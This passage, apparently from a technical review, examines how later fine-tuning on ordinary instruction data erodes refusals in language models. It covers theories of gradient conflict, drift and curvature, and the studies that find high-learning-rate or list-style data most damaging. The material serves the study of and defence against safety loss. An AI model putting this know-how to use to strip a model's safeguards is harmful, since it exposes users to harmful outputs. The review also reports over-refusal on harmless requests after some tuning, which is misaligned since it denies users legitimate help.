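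In the second stage, the LoRA matrices moved by between 4.5% and 16.1% of the size of the first-stage adapter, again in a nearly perpendicular direction. The largest movement came on UltraFeedback, which showed no forgetting on average, so distance alone doesn't predict a loss. Both diagnostics cover only the LoRA matrices. The distances also depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, since doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the model unchanged.

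### Testing what models do

The experiment is also limited to one model, LoRA training and a single random seed. It scores fixed answers, which may differ from what the model would write.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models for safety and helpfulness, in both orders, using DPO and LoRA with three seeds. He tested them as agents on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another language model graded each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't give the amount. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed a dose and changed the patient's record, but afterward it asked for the dose.

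Plaut expected helpfulness training to undo this caution, but most of it survived. He measures persistence as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness alone) ÷ (safety after safety alone − safety after helpfulness alone)

A persistence of 0 means that helpfulness training completely reversed the safety training, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. Persistence averaged 0.84 over the four models. The persistence of helpfulness when safety training came second was much lower, at 0.11 or 0.04 depending on β, and neither value is clearly different from zero.

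The same formula, applied to the HH-RLHF margins of Bhandari and colleagues, gives 0.83 for harmlessness and 0.59 for helpfulness. The close match on harmlessness is probably a coincidence, since the two experiments measure very different things. But in both, safety training damaged helpfulness more than helpfulness training damaged safety.

This doesn't contradict the finding that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. The caution in these agents came from Plaut's own training. Before that training, all four models scored poorly on safety, even though their developers had trained them to be safe. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak.

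Across all his training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and training on both objectives at once followed the same pattern. GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the examples, scored well on both, so behaviour that serves both objectives exists. His training may have failed to produce it, since the joint training had far fewer comparisons to learn from.

### Longer sequences and reinforcement learning

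Commercial training often has more than two stages. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, web search, online shopping tasks and instruction following, in that order. They used reinforcement learning in every stage, but began the search and shopping stages with some imitation learning. They tested all four abilities after each stage.

| After training on | Mathematics | Search | Shopping | Instruction following |
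|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shopping | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Search training hardly affected mathematics, but shopping training then erased nearly all the gains in both mathematics and search. The last stage, which was aimed at instruction following, brought the search score from 14.6 back to 33.5. Much of the search ability must therefore have survived the shopping stage in some form, even though the model no longer showed it. It is unclear whether refusals would recover in the same way, because Wang and colleagues place safety training after all four stages. Methods such as *LifeAlign* (2025) and sequential preference optimisation aim to prevent losses when a model is trained on a series of preference objectives.

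Some developers expect reinforcement learning to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a series of NVIDIA models, argues that in supervised fine-tuning, the examples for earlier tasks disappear from the data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so old behaviours continue to appear and earn reward wherever they are still useful. On this view, forgetting is likely mainly when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one on similar prompts, for example when one favours short answers and the other favours detailed reasoning.

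This argument is weaker for refusals. If a new training stage contains no harmful requests, the model rarely has reason to refuse, and the reward does nothing to preserve refusals. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this concern. Qwen3 base models trained with reinforcement learning on only general prompts ended up much less safe than those whose training included safety data and rewards. Models that had learned to reason about safety in an earlier stage kept much more of their safety.

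Reinforcement learning alone did not prevent forgetting in NVIDIA's next model either. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that training for strict instruction following made answers less appealing to people, while later RLHF barely affected instruction following. They therefore reversed the previous model's order and trained instruction following first, so that RLHF could make the answers appealing again. They conclude that the best order depends on the model and its data, and that even a good order doesn't stop abilities from drifting as the number of stages grows.

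The clearest evidence on how responses to harmful requests change across a full sequence of training stages comes from the open OLMo 3 models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions released after each stage. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the ordinary chat version gave unsafe answers to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of training. On another, the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. The rate rose after DPO in both the chat and reasoning versions, then fell on the first benchmark after reinforcement learning. Sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 also rose at the DPO stage. These results show that a model can be safer midway through training than at the end, but they don't show that DPO itself caused the increases, because each stage uses different data as well as a different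 method.

How much safety a model loses also depends on the amount of later training and the model's size. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters for safety with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems using settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. The further a model's outputs diverged from those of the safety-trained version, the lower its safety reward fell, and larger models lost less. The helpfulness reward also fell, which suggests that a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is not the only problem, since such a conflict should raise one reward as the other falls.

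## How an update can undo earlier training: conflict, drift and curvature

Researchers give three main explanations for how an update undoes earlier training. The update may oppose the earlier objective (gradient conflict). It may move the weights away from values that suited that objective (drift). Or training may curve towards the few directions in which the earlier behaviour is most easily damaged (curvature). All three explanations depend on how small changes to the weights affect the loss on the earlier objective.

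### Gradient conflict

Write θ for the list of all the model's weights and Δθ for a small change in them. If the change is small enough, the old loss behaves like a straight slope:

change in old loss ≈ g_old · Δθ

Here g_old is the gradient of the old loss, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the products. A gradient descent step on the new objective sets Δθ = −η g_new, where η is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

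change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) = −η × |g_old| × |g_new| × cos φ

where |g| is the length of a gradient and φ is the angle between the two. A negative cosine therefore means that the step raises the old loss while lowering the new one, which is what the cosine test of Bhandari and colleagues checks for.

Gradient conflict can explain forgetting only if the old loss still has a slope at the weights where earlier training ended and the new gradient opposes that slope. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) examines the second condition one weight at a time, which is possible because the dot product of the two gradients is a sum over weights. Between 50% and 75% of the weights contributed to raising the earlier loss, and the rest to lowering it. The harmful contributions were stronger, so the dot product was negative and the gradients conflicted.

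Conflict isn't always so clear, since Bhandari and colleagues found cosines near zero. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that conflict is sufficient to break refusals but not necessary, because training on examples chosen for low conflict also broke them.

The assumption that the harmlessness loss still has a slope fails in the two-weight model. Harmlessness training ends at a = 1 and b = 0, where the gradient of the harmlessness loss, ½(a − 1)², is zero. The first-order formula therefore predicts no damage from any step, and the cosine between the two gradients is undefined because one of them is zero. Yet helpfulness training then raises the harmlessness loss to 0.5.

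### Drift away from an optimum

To account for that damage, the approximation has to include how the slope changes:

change in old loss ≈ g_old · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. At a minimum of the old loss, g_old is zero, so only the second-order term remains. That term can't be negative there, so every small move either leaves the old loss unchanged or raises it. Later training can therefore do damage without opposing the old objective, just by moving the weights when nothing in the new loss holds them in place.

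For language models, researchers often replace H with the Fisher information, F. To compute it, let the model answer many prompts, take the gradient s of each answer's log probability, and average the products:

F = average of s sᵀ

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the answers' log probabilities change as the weights move along v. A high value means a small move in that direction changes the model's behaviour a lot. For a small weight change Δθ, the KL divergence between the old model and the updated one is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. There is no first-order term because the divergence is zero when the models are identical and is never negative. If the old model's answers were already ideal, the divergence equals the rise in the old loss.

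The two-weight model shows the calculation. Let its answer to a harmful request be a number scattered around a with a variance of 1. The Fisher information for harmlessness is then 1 for a and 0 for b. Helpfulness training moves the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so Δθ = (1, 1) and

½ΔθᵀFΔθ = ½(1 × 1² + 0 × 1²) = 0.5

This equals the model's final loss because the loss function is exactly quadratic. Moving to (1, 2), the setting that serves both objectives, would have covered a longer distance but done no damage, because it changes only b.

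Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the same term as half the squared distance the weights move, times the curvature in that direction. To test the formula, they pretrained a language model with 60 million weights and then fine-tuned it on code. The formula closely matched the rise in pretraining loss at low fine-tuning learning rates but overestimated it at high ones.

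Watts and colleagues also changed the curvature by pretraining models with sharpness-aware minimization. This method steps to nearby weights where the loss is worse and uses the gradient from there, which steers training towards flatter regions. With this method, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 after the models learned code, compared with 0.5 for ordinary models that had learned it equally well. The curvature in the fine-tuning direction was also lower, which is consistent with the explanation. In a larger model, with a billion weights, the method reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics but did not help after training on music. All of these results concern general ability rather than refusals.

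The weakest premise is that earlier training ends at an optimum. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) probed seven trained transformers and found that the slope still predicted the effect of small steps. In some runs, the curvature along the task's direction was negative, which is impossible at a minimum. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training increased the harmlessness margin, which also suggests that earlier training had not reached an optimum, since no later training can improve on an exact one. DPO on consistently labelled pairs has no finite optimum, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

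Drift in a random direction would also do very little damage. Suppose that harmlessness depends on ten directions with a curvature of 1,000 each, in a model with 84 million trainable weights. A random move of length 1 would raise the loss by about 0.00006 on average, while the same move along one of the ten directions would raise it by 500 if the quadratic formula still held at that distance. Serious forgetting therefore requires updates that move the weights along the sensitive directions.

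In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), Peng, Zhang and colleagues found that updates for a new task fall disproportionately along directions in which the old task's loss curves sharply. They studied networks much simpler than chat models. Nearly 10% of the new update lay in the 0.06% of directions with the sharpest curvature, over 150 times the share expected by chance. The overlap appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. The second-order (curvature) term followed the early rise in the old task's loss, while the first-order (gradient) term missed most of it and sometimes predicted an improvement. They argue that earlier training leaves the weight matrices dominated by a few directions, which confine both the new gradients and the old task's sensitive directions to the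 same small region. They prove a version of this for simplified networks with at least two layers.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes another reason drift isn't random: later training partly reverts along a persistent direction set early in the model's training.

### Curvature that bends the path

Turbal, Metevier, Springer and Korolova (2026) argue that an update can start perpendicular to every sensitive direction and still end up moving along them. They call the combination of three premises the Alignment Instability Condition:

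1. Harmlessness depends on a few sharply curved directions. Nearly all of its Fisher information lies in them.
2. The new gradient has almost no component in those directions when training starts.
3. The curvature of the new loss turns the gradient towards those directions as the weights move.

The curvature of the new loss determines the path the parameters take during training, and how much this raises the old loss depends on the old loss's curvature.

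The argument treats training as continuous motion. The weights move with velocity −g, where g is the gradient of the new loss. The gradient itself changes as they move, which gives the path an acceleration of H_new g, where H_new is the Hessian of the new loss. After a short time t,

displacement ≈ −t g + ½ t² H_new g

By the second premise, the velocity term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. By the third, the acceleration term does contribute, so displacement into them grows as t². Damage grows as the square of that displacement, and therefore as t⁴. If γ is the size of the acceleration in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sharpness, then

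damage ≈ ½ (½ γ t²)² = γ² t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16, and tripling it multiplies the damage by 81.

A new pair of losses shows this at work. Let the harmlessness loss be ½b² and the helpfulness loss be −a − 2ab, and start at (0, 0). Only b matters for harmlessness. The helpfulness gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first small step changes only a. But once a is positive, increasing b improves helpfulness as well. As a result, a grows roughly as t and b as t². The harmlessness loss is about 0.00005 at t = 0.1 and 0.0008 at t = 0.2, sixteen times as much. (This helpfulness loss has no minimum, but only the early movement matters here.)

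If the argument is right, refusals could look intact for a while and then fail quickly. A defence that removes the sensitive part of the update only at the start could also fail, because the danger would develop later.

### Do the premises hold for language models?

There is fair evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher information separately for each block of weights, using 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions. The strongest direction in each block accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27% for science. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a few sharply curved dimensions dominate fine-tuning, though it studies improvement on the new task.

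Turbal and colleagues found concentrated sensitivity in two small chat models, again using 100 examples. An estimate built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero directions, so some concentration was guaranteed. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is more informative because both of its estimates have this limit.

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that safety has its own directions. This is compatible with the premise, which allows sensitive directions to serve other abilities too. But such overlap would make those directions harder to protect without also restricting useful learning.

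It is less clear whether those directions are sharp in an aligned model. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the safety Fisher about 100 times smaller across most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the safety Fisher grew 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the middle layers became even flatter. They conclude that fine-tuning makes refusals fragile again near the output.

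Some of this change may reflect only the model's confidence. The estimate squares the gradient of the log probability of a stored refusal, on prompts from the safety training set. In a model with one weight w that refuses with probability p = σ(w), this gradient is 1 − p. Raising p from 50% to 95% reduces its square from 0.25 to 0.0025, which is also a factor of 100. A model that has become less likely to refuse would therefore look sharper by this estimate. Confidence alone doesn't explain why the increase was limited to the last layers, but a measurement taken after fine-tuning can't show that sharpness caused the loss.

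The premise that updates start perpendicular to the sensitive directions may not hold either. Peng and colleagues derive a strong overlap with those directions at the first step, at least in their simplified networks. With such an overlap, damage initially grows as t² even if the training path doesn't bend. Being perpendicular to the wrong direction also offers little protection. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues take the difference in weights between an aligned and an unaligned model as the alignment direction, and report that changes perpendicular to it quickly damage safety.

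The premise about bending has the least evidence. Turbal and colleagues did not measure γ in a language model because the calculation required too much compute. Their experiments also did not plot damage against training time, which would directly test a fourth-power law.

### Does the fourth-power law follow?

The theorem assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers. If the model's harmlessness loss still has a slope, the damage includes a term proportional to t, which is larger than t⁴ early on and can have either sign. A more general version of the theorem doesn't require ideal answers, but it assumes that the damage is at least the second-order term, apart from a small error. It therefore doesn't account for a remaining slope either.

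The proof also has a gap. It allows an approximation error that grows as t³, which at short times is larger than the t⁴ damage the theorem is supposed to guarantee, so the error could cancel that damage.

A small change to the last example shows that this can happen. If we keep the helpfulness loss and the starting point but change the harmlessness loss to ½(b − a²)², the Fisher information at (0, 0) is the same as before, and all three premises still hold. Training again makes a grow as t and b as t², but the harmlessness loss is now zero along the curve b = a², and the path stays very close to that curve. At t = 0.1 the loss is about 0.000000005, a ten-thousandth of what the fourth-power law predicts.

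An extension of the theorem covers sensitive directions that rotate during training, and it rules out this counterexample by requiring the path's bending to outweigh the rotation. The more defensible claim is therefore that damage can grow as t⁴ when the model starts at an optimum, the initial overlap is negligible, and the path bends into the sensitive directions faster than they rotate. This claim applies only while the weights remain close to where they started.

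To test a simpler idea, Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed ΔθᵀFΔθ, twice the second-order damage, from the finished weight changes. When they trained all the weights, this score was mostly higher for harmful data and bad advice than for ordinary data. It did not single out a set of 100 ordinary instructions chosen because they tend to break safety, and it did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA. The score supports the formula for drift, but it can't show what path the weights took during training.

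An earlier version of the argument used the word "inevitable", which these results don't support. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school maths. Training all the weights on the same data raised the score to 1.77 for the summaries and 1.38 for the maths. The June 2026 abstract uses more cautious wording, with the conditions described as "sufficient" for degradation and protection based on the initial gradient described as something that "can fail".

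Sudden failures alone don't show that a fourth-power law is at work, because other shapes of loss produce them too. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes basins in which a model performs almost identically everywhere, surrounded by regions where it loses its abilities. Safety training creates a smaller basin inside the one created by pretraining. A model crossing the edge of a basin would also seem to perform normally until it abruptly failed. Frequent measurements early in training could distinguish the two explanations, since a fourth-power law predicts a specific rate of growth before the collapse.

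### How the three explanations combine

Conflict, drift and curvature mostly describe the same process. In the original two-weight model, the harmlessness gradient is zero when helpfulness training starts, so the two gradients do not yet conflict. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (1.2, 0.2), where the harmlessness gradient is (0.2, 0) and the helpfulness gradient is (−1.6, −1.6). This drift has created a conflict between the gradients, and the cosine between them is now −0.71.

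If the steps are very small, the first-order damage from each one adds up to the full 0.5. The second-order formula gives the same 0.5 in one calculation from the starting point. The curvature of the old loss determines how quickly its gradient grows as the weights drift, and the curvature of the new loss helps determine the direction of that drift.

Training steps have finite size, so curvature can also do damage within a single step. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* isolates this effect by fine-tuning Pythia-70M, a small language model, on narrow data and then returning it to pretraining data. It splits each step's effect on the fine-tuned behaviour into a first-order and a second-order part. The second-order part mattered more when the fine-tuning data contained a larger share of narrow examples. Curvature could therefore erase the behaviour even without gradient conflict.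 This independently supports the claim that the old loss's curvature causes damage, but it doesn't test whether the new loss bends the path.

### What a cosine near zero can rule out

Bhandari and colleagues computed their cosines over 84 million LoRA weights, and the lowest average was −0.007. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, positive or negative. The measured value is tiny as an angle but about 64 times what pure chance would produce, so it doesn't show that the gradients were unrelated. (Real gradients favour certain directions, which makes larger chance values more likely.)

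The cosine also ignores the lengths of the gradients. For a small step,

rise in old loss ÷ fall in new loss ≈ −cos φ × |g_old| / |g_new|

If the old and new gradients are equally long, a cosine of −0.007 between them means that the old loss rises by 0.7% of the amount by which the new loss falls. That would rule out conflict as the cause of a large rise in the old loss. If the old gradient were 50 times as long as the new one, the figure would be 35%.

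Noise can hide a much stronger conflict than the measured cosine suggests. Each gradient comes from a limited batch of examples, and the random parts of two gradients are almost perpendicular in so many dimensions. If the noise in each gradient is ten times as long as the signal, a true cosine of −0.7 shows up as about −0.007. Averaging over larger batches would reveal whether this is happening. Many optimisers also rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step may point in a different direction from the measured gradient.

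A near-zero cosine is therefore evidence against two long, cleanly measured gradients pulling in opposite directions. It can't rule out drift, damage in a few sharp directions, or a weak conflict that builds up over hundreds of steps. A more useful measure would weight the new gradient by the old objective's sensitivity. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does this with what it calls Fisher energy:

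Fisher energy = gᵀFg / |g|²

Here g is the new gradient and F is the Fisher information for the earlier tasks. The energy was much higher in a small model that forgot its earlier tasks than in a large pretrained one that kept them. Measuring it for refusals throughout fine-tuning would also show whether the updates were turning towards directions that strongly affect refusals.

Even a good measure of the weights doesn't show which answers become more likely. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) makes this criticism of gradient-based explanations and instead derives how fine-tuning changes the probability of an acceptable answer. It separates the effect of the new data from a "rebound" that depends on the model's current answers. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probability of answers the model already favours,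 with the strongest reduction when the model favours only a few.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its compliant answers are spread evenly over ten opening words. If every refusal starts with the same word, the formula gives a rebound of −0.89, where a negative number means a push away from refusing. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten opening words, the rebound is only −0.08. A model that has learned one stock refusal may therefore lose it more easily than a model that has learned many ways to decline.

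## Why a little ordinary instruction data weakens refusals

In their 2023 experiments with ordinary data, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with Meta's recommended settings and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They used one pass through the data for each model. The datasets included Alpaca, Dolly (a similar collection), and LLaVA-Instruct (a set of instructions about images).

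| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two causes, forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and either could produce these results. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most, in both models and on every dataset. Qi and colleagues suspect that safety training had covered these categories thinly, though uneven coverage in the pretraining text could also explain the pattern.

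### One hundred examples

Guo and colleagues used far less data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 steps, making five passes in batches of 20. They tested the model on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had collected, used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and averaged the results over two random seeds. They also tracked its performance on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

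| Training method | Harmful compliance, 100 examples | Harmful compliance, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |

Before this training, the model complied with 6.2% of the harmful requests and scored 68.6% on MMLU. The effect also appeared beyond Llama and Alpaca. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's compliance from 7.3% to 63.6%, and 100 Dolly examples raised the two models' compliance to 66.9% and 73.6%.

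Extra safety training didn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, which lowered its compliance with harmful requests to 0%. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, its compliance rose to 59.6%. A copy given only 256 extra safety examples rose from 0% to 85.7%, worse than the model with no extra safety training. A copy trained for safety with DPO rose from 0% to 67.0%. On StrongReject, a separate test of harmful requests, the 10,000 safety examples had raised the share handled safely from 44.8% to 90.5%, and the 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%.

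LoRA appeared to preserve refusals when the model was trained on 100 examples, but with 5,000, harmful compliance reached 44.8%, within the range that Cao and colleagues measured after LoRA training on everyday instructions. The model may have learned very little from the 100 examples, since that run took only about 20 steps and barely changed its MMLU score. The general tests don't measure how well each model learned to answer like the Alpaca examples, so it's unclear whether LoRA protected refusals or just slowed all learning.

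### Was the loss of general ability mild?

Guo and colleagues report that refusals collapse while general ability declines mildly. In the Llama results, refusals did decline more, but the model also lost almost a third of its measured knowledge, which few developers would call mild. The original model scored 43.6 points above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, and full fine-tuning on 100 examples removed 13.6 of those points, or 31%. Over the same 25 steps, the share of harmful requests that the model did not carry out fell from 93.8% to 24.6%, a relative drop of 74%.

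With 5,000 examples, the order reverses. MMLU fell to 28.0%, 93% of the way to guessing, while the loss of refusals was 69%. The comparison is rough because the two tests measure different things, but general ability clearly did not hold up better at this scale. Harmful compliance fell slightly, from 75.4% to 71.2%, possibly because a model that has lost most of its knowledge may struggle to write a usable harmful answer. Qi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why further passes through the data did not make their models more harmful.

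The results for Qwen fit the claim much better. After 100 examples, Qwen had lost 61% of its refusals and only 9% of its MMLU score above guessing. After 5,000, the losses were 55% and 48%.

### How much is due to the training settings?

A few thousand everyday instructions shouldn't normally erase a model's knowledge, so Guo and colleagues' training was probably too aggressive. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 20 for full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128, and found that a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with smaller batches generally weakened refusals more.

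Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that others treat as unavoidable. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each update. Harmful compliance was 16.0% with ordinary settings and 4.6% with the best ones. The best settings also raised the score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10, from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, tuning the settings lowered harmful compliance from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

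Two smaller models benefited even more. On one set of harmful requests, tuning the settings cut compliance from 63.5% to 13.3% in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and from 49.0% to 18.3% in a Phi model. Settings therefore explain most of the loss of refusals in these models, but the remaining compliance rates are still too high for many uses.

The effect of longer training depends on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, harmful compliance stayed high regardless of the number of passes through the data. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with more passes. This may help explain why, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out, Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five passes than after one, while another team found that harm generally rose with more passes. The paper also notes that most researchers run each experiment once, with fixed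 settings, because training is expensive.

Some of the improvement from tuning may only reflect how answers are worded. Kim and colleagues counted a reply as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!", so a reply that explained a crime and mentioned that it was illegal would pass. However, a GPT-4o judge also rated the tuned models' replies as less harmful on average. A more serious problem is that the tuned models did worse on complex but harmless requests, where Llama's score fell from 80.5% to 74.8% and Qwen's from 88.6% to 80.0%. Some of the recovered safety may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

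Kim and colleagues' own remedy keeps a running average of the weights during training:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

With η = 0.25, harmful compliance was 2.7% after training on Dolly. The paper's explanation is that the original model remains part of the average, but the formula doesn't support that. Each update shrinks the original model's share to a quarter of its previous size, so after ten updates it is below one in a million. If each training step instead starts from the average, the method shortens every step by about a quarter, much like lowering the learning rate.

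They also found that harmful compliance rose with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared while general ability was still declining slowly, so refusals are more fragile than general ability in this model. But the result doesn't show that small random changes are dangerous, because the noise that destroyed refusals was not small. It had a standard deviation of 0.004, which across almost 7 billion weights moves them a total distance of about 330.

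This evidence does not prove that a lower learning rate would have preserved refusals in the models of Guo and colleagues, who trained a newer Llama on far fewer examples. The most useful check would be to repeat the 100-example run at several learning rates and compare models that learned the examples equally well.

### Which data does the most damage?

The choice of data can matter more than the settings. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on samples from ORCA, a Microsoft instruction dataset that includes many multi-step reasoning tasks. Harmful compliance was 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. The ORCA models also scored higher on MT-Bench, so a failure to learn doesn't explain their low compliance.

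Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, distinguish open-ended instructions from tasks with a definite answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven datasets of tasks with definite answers, covering yes-or-no questions, school maths, sentence completion and multiple choice. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0% on one set of requests and fell from 19% to between 14% and 18% on another. Training still improved the model's accuracy on the tasks, from 19% to 30% on school maths and from 27% to 94% on one sentence-completion test.

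When Eiras and colleagues reworded the same kinds of questions as commands with full-sentence answers, training on most of the datasets weakened refusals more. The form of the data therefore matters independently of its subject. This may be because training on single-letter answers or short calculations teaches a model little about responding to open requests, whereas training on Alpaca repeatedly teaches it to begin a helpful answer as soon as someone asks for something, and harmful requests have the same form.

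Eiras and colleagues concluded that well-meaning users are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident with this kind of data. However, their comparison with instruction data is weaker than it looks. They compared their 0% with the 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues reported for Alpaca and Dolly, but Qi and colleagues used full fine-tuning and a different set of harmful requests, while Eiras and colleagues used LoRA with a low learning rate and a single pass.

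*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the conclusion on three models and seven tasks. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ weakened refusals much more in all three models on most tasks. A Mistral model that complied with 65.5% of harmful requests before training became substantially worse even at the lower rate. The higher rate also tended to improve task accuracy, so a developer who picks settings by accuracy alone would often choose the ones that weaken refusals most.

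Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, look instead at how the later fine-tuning data relates to the original safety data. They started from a Llama-2 model with no safety training and taught copies of it to chat and to refuse. For each copy, they chose safety examples that were as similar as possible to the later data, as different as possible, or random. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal states at the end of each example. They then fine-tuned every copy on the later data.

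Models usually kept more of their refusals when their safety data was dissimilar to the data they were later trained on. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter copies trained on Alpaca gave harmful answers to 44.7% of requests if their safety data was similar to Alpaca and 39.7% if it was dissimilar. After training on dialogue summaries, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%. These gaps are small for a test of about 300 requests, where each figure has a sampling error of nearly 3 points. Randomly selected safety data should fall between the two, but with 1,000 safety examples it led to the most harmful answers after Alpaca.

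The largest gap they emphasise is 10.3 points (80.3% compared with 70.0%), in a 13-billion-parameter model after training on dialogue summaries. But the models with similar safety data were already more harmful before any later training, averaging 16.7% compared with 10.3%. Similarity may therefore have made the original safety training less effective as well as less durable.

Hsiung and colleagues also report that small groups of examples with the same format, particularly requests for lists, were unusually damaging. This fits the importance of form, since many answers to harmful requests are numbered steps, like the bank robbery plan. But similarity in general is a poor predictor of damage. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA, the dataset that did no damage, was more similar to a set of safety data than Alpaca or Dolly were. All the similarities were close to zero, so they doubt that the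 difference explains why ORCA was safe.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, also treat data similarity as a factor, but within a theory that safety and capability fundamentally trade off. They start from the observation that fine-tuning for a capability "inevitably compromises safety". The ORCA results and the low-rate results of Eiras and colleagues are counterexamples to that general statement, because those models gained ability with little or no loss of refusals. A trade-off may still exist for particular kinds of data, or when a developer wants the last few points of accuracy.

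### Data with little gradient conflict

If form matters so much, a few bad examples in Alpaca might be responsible. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients aligned with those of harmful training data, then training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples.

With one ranking method, the low-conflict examples produced harmful compliance rates of 53% to 55% across three versions of Llama, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With a second method, the range was 62% to 71%. In one case, the low-conflict examples led to more harmful compliance than the random ones (70.6% versus 63.4%). That difference could be noise, because two sets of runs on 100 random examples with that version of Llama differed by almost 4 points.

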